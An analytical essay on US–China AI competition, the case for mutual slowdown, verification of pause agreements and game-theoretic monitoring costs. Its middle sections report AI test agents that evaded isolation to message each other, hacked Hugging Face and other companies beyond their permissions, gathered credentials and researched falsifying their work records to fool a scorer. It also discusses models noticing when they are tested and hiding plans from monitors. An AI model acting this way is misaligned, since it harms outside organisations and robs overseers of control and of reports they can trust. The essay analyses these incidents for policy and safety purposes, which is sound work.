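On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His estimate of the American lead is close to most of the others.

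Even a short lead could be valuable if AI research sped up enough. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace.

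But it has had only seven months to turn that progress into weapons its forces can use. Fearon expects this to be slow, and thinks the greatest military benefit could go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best. Cyberattacks don't need factories, so they are probably the fastest way for a country to use a lead.

Rendall and colleagues think the world is arguably in the early stages of the speed-up, because AI agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks by themselves, now do a crucial share of the programming at AI companies. But if Amodei's figures are right, no American company has yet pulled far ahead of the others, and the American companies as a group haven't left China behind. Either the speed-up is still small, or followers are getting much the same benefit from it.

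Theft could cut a lead short at any time, and some companies are trying to make it harder. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. If this works, the American lead might last longer, but other developers could still catch up through their own research. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match its own agents' hacking ability soon.

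### What a smaller prize changes

If governments believe coming first is worth less, each has less reason to race and less to fear from a rival that races. The simple model used earlier, in which a world without superintelligence scores 0, shows both effects. Suppose Fearon is right, and victory is worth only 0.2 and defeat only −0.2.

| | Original prize | Smaller prize | Smaller prize and smaller catastrophe |
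|---|---|---|---|
| Victory, defeat, catastrophe | 1, −1, −9 | 0.2, −0.2, −9 | 0.2, −0.2, −1.8 |
| A country waits if its rival waits once its risk of losing control exceeds | 10% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Confidence it needs that its rival will wait, if that risk is 20% | 44% | 9% | 44% |

If coming first brought only the smaller prize, a country would keep an agreement even when it thought the risk of losing control of AI was fairly low. It would also need much less confidence that its rival would comply, because a rival that cheated and won would gain little power over it.

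The last column shows that if superintelligence were weaker in every way, so that losing control of it was also only a fifth as bad, the incentives would be the same as before. Fearon's argument therefore helps the case for restraint only if losing control of a superintelligence that couldn't defeat a nuclear deterrent would still be very dangerous.

There is good reason to think it might. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities. An AI system that had escaped human control would have no cities to lose, so nuclear weapons could fail to restrain it even if they limited what a country gained from superintelligence. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own account. He does worry that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and an AI that could do this could presumably also make them for its own purposes.

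### What researchers think about the risk

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers' views on loss of control. They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, and roughly 15 per cent replied. Some estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause either outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

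These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The wording clearly affected the answers, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. They also disagreed widely. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the averages to about 16 and 19 per cent, far above the medians.

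In the same survey, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would exist by 2043. Power-seeking behaviour might lead to loss of control.

A smaller, more recent survey helps to explain the disagreement. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The survey also suggests that experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts on loss of control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and avoid being shut down. That argument is central to the case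 for taking loss of control seriously.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor express the first group's view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that people can and should keep control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

A more basic problem with using the surveys to decide whether to race is that researchers were asked how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much that depends on the pace of development. A median answer of 5 per cent could come from researchers who expect a risk of 8 per cent in a race and 2 per cent with restraint, or from researchers who expect 5 per cent either way, in which case slowing down would not reduce the risk. Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026.

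### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave each agent software with a known weakness and told it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they could install software through an internal service, and they found a way to leave messages there.

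The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

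Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The program did not check how they had got the codes, so the attack gained them nothing.

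Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others researched ways to falsify the records of their own work in order to fool the scoring program. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service after it broke down, which happened to erase the messages. It then restarted the tests without knowing that the agents had been using the service to communicate on this scale. The attack on Hugging Face was well under way by 11 July, but OpenAI didn't link the attack to its agents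 until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings or didn't act on them.

METR's findings have limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had over a thousand very long records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also says it worries that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

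Nobody outside OpenAI has established why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what outsiders would need in order to find out, including the ability to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI partly blames its training, because it found that one of the main model's training runs had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which the agents then did more often.

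### Other break-ins

Other companies had this problem too. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists two similar cases. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside tester accidentally left it with internet access. In September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May by guessing passwords or finding them in public files. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

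Break-ins seem to be rare, at least at Anthropic, where models broke into three organisations in 141,000 runs. But companies run their models so often that rare behaviour still happens. Both Anthropic and Google reported their break-ins long after they happened, and there may be others that nobody has found.

### What do the incidents say about superintelligence?

These were mostly tests of hacking, in which OpenAI had told its models to break into software and had given them fewer safeguards than the versions it sells. Nothing published suggests that harm was the models' goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. The incident therefore falls short of loss of control as defined here, because people could still correct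 the systems.

Known safeguards might even have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI normally uses other AI models to check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't monitoring these tests. It says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the instructions and controls from its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can keep AI under control.

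But these safeguards may not work as well on a superintelligence. Monitoring an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes down its real plans. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can already often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. The agents in July tried to fool a scoring program, and a more capable system might try to fool the people in charge.

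The incident also gives some support to the theory of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and, without being told to, began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They were trying to get a good score, and more access looked like a way to get one. The theory predicts this pattern, though the incident was small in scale and the agents had come to treat hacking as their job.

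The break-ins should make people more confident that AI systems will sometimes do things their developers have forbidden, and that developers may be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop a system far more intelligent than its developers. Someone who put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent before July has reason to raise that estimate, but the incidents don't justify any particular new number.

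### Does competition make developers careless?

If developers would take the same risks without a rival, an agreement to slow down would give them more time but wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. The clearest evidence that competition matters is that the leading American companies' safety policies include clauses about relaxing safeguards if other developers do. The companies would have had little reason to include these clauses unless they expected competition to put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

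The evidence on testing is more ambiguous. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests. Both could be true, because automated tests save time but can miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

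We can't tell from OpenAI's published account whether the race also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors but didn't run them on these tests, and it restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong. It cited weak monitoring, flawed training and poor communication between teams, not pressure from rivals, and companies make mistakes like these without any competition. To show that racing was to blame, a researcher would need to know whether managers had rejected safeguards to save time, and OpenAI hasn't said that they did.

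The number of developers creates a risk of its own. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one will go ahead first, even if nobody is trying to win a race. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce this risk only if both governments controlled the companies in their own countries.

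### Companies that slowed down

Two leading companies slowed down in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that competition leaves no room for caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and said that the work on safeguards had significantly delayed its research. In late September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour.

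OpenAI was responding to a public embarrassment. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, according to UA.News, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

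Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. By his figures, it is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. But Anthropic is still doing smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time. Outsiders can't easily check how far the delay is setting Anthropic back.

These pauses show that a company will give up some weeks when it can spare them, but not what it would do if pausing would probably lose it first place. Amodei, who heads the company that has just slowed down, thinks competition limits how careful it can be. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to require precautions by law, because he doesn't believe every company will take them voluntarily.

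He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the initial six-week delay, because it would give American competitors only a few months behind more time to overtake the company. Anthropic also went public on 19 November, and its new shareholders may be less patient than its founders.

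## Whether each side could check the other

Two governments can both prefer a mutual pause to a race and still race, because neither can be sure the other has stopped. Checks only have to reassure each side if the situation is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also have to detect cheating early enough for the other country to respond.

### What inspectors would look at

An agreement to slow AI could cover chips, data centres, training runs and research, which get harder to check in roughly that order. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on chips because they are physical objects, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. Two of its co-authors, Miles Brundage and Corin Katzke, argue against racing, but the report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification would be.

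Counting chips needs little new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. But a chip count doesn't show whether the chips are being used to run a model for customers or to train a forbidden one.

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably verify compliance with rules about what a data centre computes, but that this should be possible after five years of serious effort.

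| What is checked | How | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, spying | Mostly, without the other country's permission |
| Declared chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Yes, if both countries admit inspectors |
| What declared chips are computing | Secure chips or devices on the network | Not reliably; perhaps within a few years |
| Small or hidden clusters | Spying, records of chip sales | Only in part |
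| Research ideas | Interviews, access to staff, publication | Poorly |

The third row needs the most new work. The method that Harack and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. While a data centre runs a computation, trusted hardware produces a short code, a kind of fingerprint, from the program and data involved. The code reveals nothing about them.
2. The country later takes the original program and data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
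3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint, so the country can't substitute something harmless.
4. They run agreed tests on the material and release only the results, such as whether the computation was a large training run.

Some leading chips can already produce such fingerprints through a feature called confidential computing. Harack (2026), *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic that ran code on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. But its designers had commercial customers in mind, and he wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

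Separate devices attached to a data centre's network could provide a second source of fingerprints. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, whereas a new security feature inside the chips would take years to reach enough chips. The devices can also be simple enough for both countries to inspect, while nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. However, nobody has tried the network method on a large scale, and its cost is unknown.

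None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Harack and colleagues assume that a developer could spread a training run over several small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. The best gaming graphics cards are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A hidden project would probably be smaller than an open one, but better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips.

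A pause agreed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on chip counts, satellites, spies and interviews. These might be enough to rule out a very large secret project for a while. They would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors would need to know what each data centre was training, not just whether it was training anything large.

### When inspection gives away secrets

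Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspection can make a country less safe. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. The two countries might then fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept.

In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this problem is acute for AI. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's other weapons. But the same AI system might plan deliveries for a shop and coordinate a swarm of military drones. To check how a country uses it, inspectors might need to see the country's algorithms, training data and plans. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control and think the harm to security will inevitably outweigh the benefit of restraint.

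They are persuasive about military uses of AI. Even Harack and colleagues, who are much more optimistic, expect that detailed rules for AI weapons would be only partly verifiable after five years of work. A limit on training requires less of inspectors, who don't need to know what a model is for to check that nobody is doing an enormous training run. With the fingerprint method, they would see even less.

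"Inevitably" is therefore too strong, but until somebody builds a system that can withstand the best American and Chinese hackers, the objection applies to the secrets governments care about most. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. That might make later agreements easier to check, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

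### What a missile treaty can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspectors could see when they verified the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the 1987 treaty, they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they went on to destroy nearly 2,700. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they could examine what came out without touring the production lines.

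The treaty's record on cheating is less encouraging. Its inspections ended in 2001, and according to the American government, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied breaking it. The United States could safely take that long because, as in Aschenbrenner's example, a few illegal missiles couldn't disarm it, but a secret superintelligence project might leave only months to respond.

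### How likely must detection be?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring an AI pause would need and how the amount changes over time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each scores the outcomes as follows, before paying for monitoring:

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2.5 | 0.6 |
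| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, but a country that secretly resumes development while the other waits (a "breakout") gains another 0.7.

Suppose the two countries agree on a level of monitoring and each pays for it in advance. If one then breaks out and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't find out in time, the cheat gets 3.2. A country with a chance p of being caught does equally well by cheating or complying when

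p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5.

On average, a country gains nothing by cheating once the chance of detection reaches p = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Detection can be this unreliable because a country caught cheating loses 1.5, about twice the 0.7 it gains if it isn't caught. The monitoring fee doesn't affect the calculation, since each country pays it whether or not it cheats.

At this threshold, cheating is unprofitable on average but would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared defeat might want that figure below 10 per cent. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed for this would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The most that both countries would spend on monitoring at the start of the pause gives a detection chance of about 49 per cent. So the agreement depends on each government believing that its rival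 weighs costs and benefits the way countries do in the model.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

The compliant country has to discover a breakout and respond before it loses its position. At the start of Gan's pause, it has 12 months to do this, even though the follower is only six months behind. The window is longer than the gap because the follower gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying the leader's advances. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it slows down as it catches up.

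The window then shrinks even if both countries comply. Companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke out two years into the pause would start from the same level of AI as before but with far more chips, so it would catch up in 5.74 months.

A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive. To keep a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout, a country with half as much time has to monitor twice as intensively. At the prices Gan chose, the cost to each country is about 10.3 divided by the window in months.

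| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Neither country will pay more for inspectors than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Their cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

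If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of nearly 14 months, longer than they have even on the first day, so the agreement would never be viable. If it cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8. By then, a cheat couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at the end of the planned 36-month pause, so the game would no longer apply. A slow response also hurts the agreement, since support for it would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

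Gan counts only the resources that inspections use. He acknowledges that his game leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If each country thought exposing its secrets was as great a burden as the inspections, the total burden would be twice what Gan counts, and the agreement would fail from the start.

If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would become safer and support would last longer, until month 25.5. Limiting the growth of computing power might gain more time, because that growth shrinks the window in Gan's equations. A cap on chips would be unpopular with the companies that sell them, but chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to count.

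### How far to trust the dates

Gan stresses that his inputs are illustrative. He assumes, for example, that control of the future is worth four times as much to each country as everything else it would get from surviving, and says no evidence guides this choice. The 12-month window comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The direction of the results therefore deserves more weight than the month in which the agreement fails, which is not a forecast.

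The payoffs also assume a less dangerous race than his simulations of the same rivalry do, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 80 per cent. Under the simulated risks, a leader who caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After six months of safety research, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, but support for the agreement then ends at month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 per cent risk, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and the agreement lasts almost no time.

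Another assumption is that a follower gains something valuable as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader ignores a breakout for all 36 months, restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first, because the follower progresses slowly once it has nothing to copy. That breakout would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks.

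The response window would be shorter between more equal countries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it could catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the original price. This complicates offering China more chips in return for a pause. It also means that China's dependence on American models, which 80,000 Hours emphasises, would make a pause easier to police.

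Two countries with equal AI would have no window for cooperation if getting ahead at all were decisive. If a country that cheated instead needed a 12-month lead to win, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead were enough, cooperation could never start.

### When does the danger end?

Gan's simulations also show that the benefit of a pause depends on what happens after it. If both countries stop for 24 months while continuing safety research, then resume, the chance of a catastrophe is 7 per cent or 79 per cent, depending on one assumption.

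The lower figure applies if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That country might, for instance, use its AI to stop the other's dangerous project. The higher figure applies if the second country continues until it finishes too. By then it will have done less safety research than the leader, and it may lose control of its own system.

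A full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe under the first assumption and 99 per cent under the second. The pause therefore removes 73 percentage points of risk in one case and 20 in the other. Even the smaller reduction would be very valuable, but these figures assume a 75 per cent chance that the leader's own full-speed development ends in catastrophe. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys would consider that far too high.

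The optimistic assumption that the winner could shut down its rival's programme also creates a problem for supporters of restraint, because that power would be close to the decisive advantage that makes countries want to race. If no country will have that power, both have to make their systems safe, and sharing safety research matters much more. In a version where only the leader pauses and both countries eventually finish, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does.

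### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It tells the story of an agreement, called Plan A, that the group recommends but does not predict.

In Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Development continues slowly until 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. The two countries then pause development until 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies may train models only at audited sites. They must also make their research public, so that none can hide a dangerous breakthrough.

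The plan is meant to work even if the two governments dislike each other. Each would install monitoring devices in the other's facilities and build its newest data centres where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing the computers it needed to get ahead. The plan doesn't give up on advanced AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor.

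Gan's model raises a problem for Plan A, because five years is much longer than 18.9 months and the plan lets computing power keep growing. The comparison is rough, since Gan's pause begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, whereas Plan A's begins years later, when AI is much more capable. The plan also has unusually strong inspections and a way to punish cheating other than restarting the race. But Plan A still needs to explain why a secret project wouldn't keep getting faster as chips accumulated. One contributor prefers a version that restricts the supply of chips instead of relying on slower progress in algorithms, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

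Better algorithms could undermine verification in either version. Like Rendall and colleagues, readers of the announcement worried that more efficient methods could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Counting chips in large data centres would then be of little use, and the plan's openness would spread the discovery. One reader wanted strict limits on publishing AI research, with Chinese researchers always present in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any new method and could use it secretly.

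Kokotajlo is open to tighter limits if there is enough political support, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. His plan tries to slow progress in algorithms. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much computing power researchers need to find better algorithms. If they need a lot, inspectors who control the large data centres also control much of the research.

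Other critics doubt that better monitoring would produce a lasting agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspectors can find a violation but can't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He adds that both sides would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible but sets out no procedures for making decisions.

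The complaint about procedures is serious for a slowdown that lasts a decade. Somebody has to decide when a model is safe enough for the next step, and the country that is behind may see every delay as a trick. A fixed restart date would avoid some of those disputes, but the countries might then resume development before solving the safety problems.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country making a bid for AI dominance should expect the others to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

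Sabotage could be a better threat than the response in Gan's game, particularly when racing is very dangerous. A country that restarts its own programme gives up the pause and joins a dangerous race, but disabling the rival's project might preserve the pause.

A government that wanted to attack a rival's AI project would still have to find it. Without inspectors, each government would depend on spies and satellites, and might attack a harmless data centre by mistake. The doubts about preventive war also apply here. If no government would dare to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, war is less likely, but threatening to bomb them is also less likely to deter anyone. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider preventive conflict most likely.

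Cyberattacks are a more believable threat because the attacker might remain anonymous. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, points out that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. A secret attack that delayed a project by two weeks would do little to enforce a pause.

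Both countries would also have to stay vulnerable, which neither is likely to want. Mueller considers whether the United States might leave its AI facilities exposed to reassure China. He thinks this would be difficult because private companies own most of them and the system is large and has a lot of spare capacity. He advises reducing vulnerabilities that might invite an attack. A government that followed this advice would be safer from sabotage, but its rival would lose the means to hold it back.

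### What one country could do alone

A country could also try to reassure its rival by promising not to use AI to threaten the rival's survival. Such promises have the weaknesses already described, and Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

A stronger signal, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", would make the threat difficult or impossible to carry out. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour, and using hardware to prevent systems from having certain abilities. China would need to check that the rules were really in place and that the United States had no other model without them. So a unilateral promise can have the same verification problem as a treaty.

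The United States could also slow down alone, as long as it had a lead. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length, which reduces it to 27 per cent. This result holds only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both countries carry on until they finish, the unilateral pause still leaves a 94 per cent risk. The pause also uses up the country's entire lead, so it has no time left if it has misjudged how fast the follower is moving.

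The timing of a unilateral slowdown also matters. A cap on monthly risk makes the leader safer when Gan considers the leader alone, but if a less careful follower is also racing, the same cap raises global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because the cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

The country that is ahead could make some preparations for a later agreement without losing any of its lead. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments track AI chips, develop their own tests for models and keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. Keeping them apart is easiest to arrange before construction starts. If a data centre shares a site with secret weapons, a government will probably refuse to let inspectors in, even if it has nothing to hide about its AI.

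## What leaders in the United States believe

Outsiders can infer what leaders believe from their public statements, reports of what they say in private, and actions that require them to give something up.

Leaders make many public statements, but they can easily misrepresent their views. A president who wanted both countries to slow down might keep quiet about it, because an eager negotiator gets worse terms and opponents at home would call him weak. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and three years later he discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev. A government could also praise restraint without meaning it, hoping that its rival would slow down first.

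Accounts of private conversations avoid some of this, but they become public only if someone passes them on, and that person may want to embarrass a colleague or may have heard only part of the discussion. The people in Washington who told Qian that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down had less reason to posture, but readers can't tell how senior they were.

A government that gives up money or votes to get something probably wants it. But policies also result from lobbying and disputes between departments, so they may not reflect anyone's considered view of AI. Even racing at great expense wouldn't show that leaders reject mutual restraint, because a country that wanted restraint but distrusted its rival would race too. An act that makes sense only if leaders want an agreement, such as spending heavily on ways to verify one, would be better evidence.

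### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan, "Winning the Race". It described a race for global dominance, but the prize was largely commercial. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The United States could win that race without building a system that could disable China's nuclear forces.

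President Trump's own statements became more pointed in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that journalists in Ireland asked him the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none, and said that "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen.

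He went further over the following days. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call to a conference where Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, was speaking. He said robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

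Taken at face value, these statements imply that he prefers a race to mutual restraint, which is the case called deadlock. In the simple model used earlier, a country that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning has this preference if the risk of losing control is below about 8 per cent. A president who believes that the United States is ahead and that AI won't take over would see little to gain from an agreement, even one that China would keep.

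But the reporter in Ireland had asked about American industry slowing down, and a president who would welcome a joint slowdown might also refuse to slow down alone. Trump's dismissal of the danger is better evidence of how he would view a joint slowdown than his talk of winning, because someone who expects no catastrophe sees nothing to gain from a pause.

Trump could also have offered to slow AI development if China did the same. He had little to lose by offering, since he could have blamed Beijing if nothing came of it, but he doesn't seem to have done so. He may see no gain in a joint slowdown, or he may worry that China would accept and then cheat.

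Trump could want to stay ahead and still accept a freeze, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. A separate VOA report says he has made clear he doesn't want to share that lead with China. This suggests he would most dislike a limit that let China catch up. But a freeze would still have to offer him something he values more than the chance to pull further ahead.

### From a "hoax" to outside auditors

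Two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed an accord with six technology companies meant to make AI safer. He called it morally binding. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document with no enforceable requirements. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that problems get fixed.

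The accord is weak evidence that Trump had changed his mind, because none of its four requirements limits how fast anyone develops AI. It also costs the government almost nothing, since the companies do the work, and it gave him something to show voters before the November elections without a fight in Congress.

Members of the administration's AI task force followed up on 3 December by meeting the companies and setting deadlines, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have its board committee meet.

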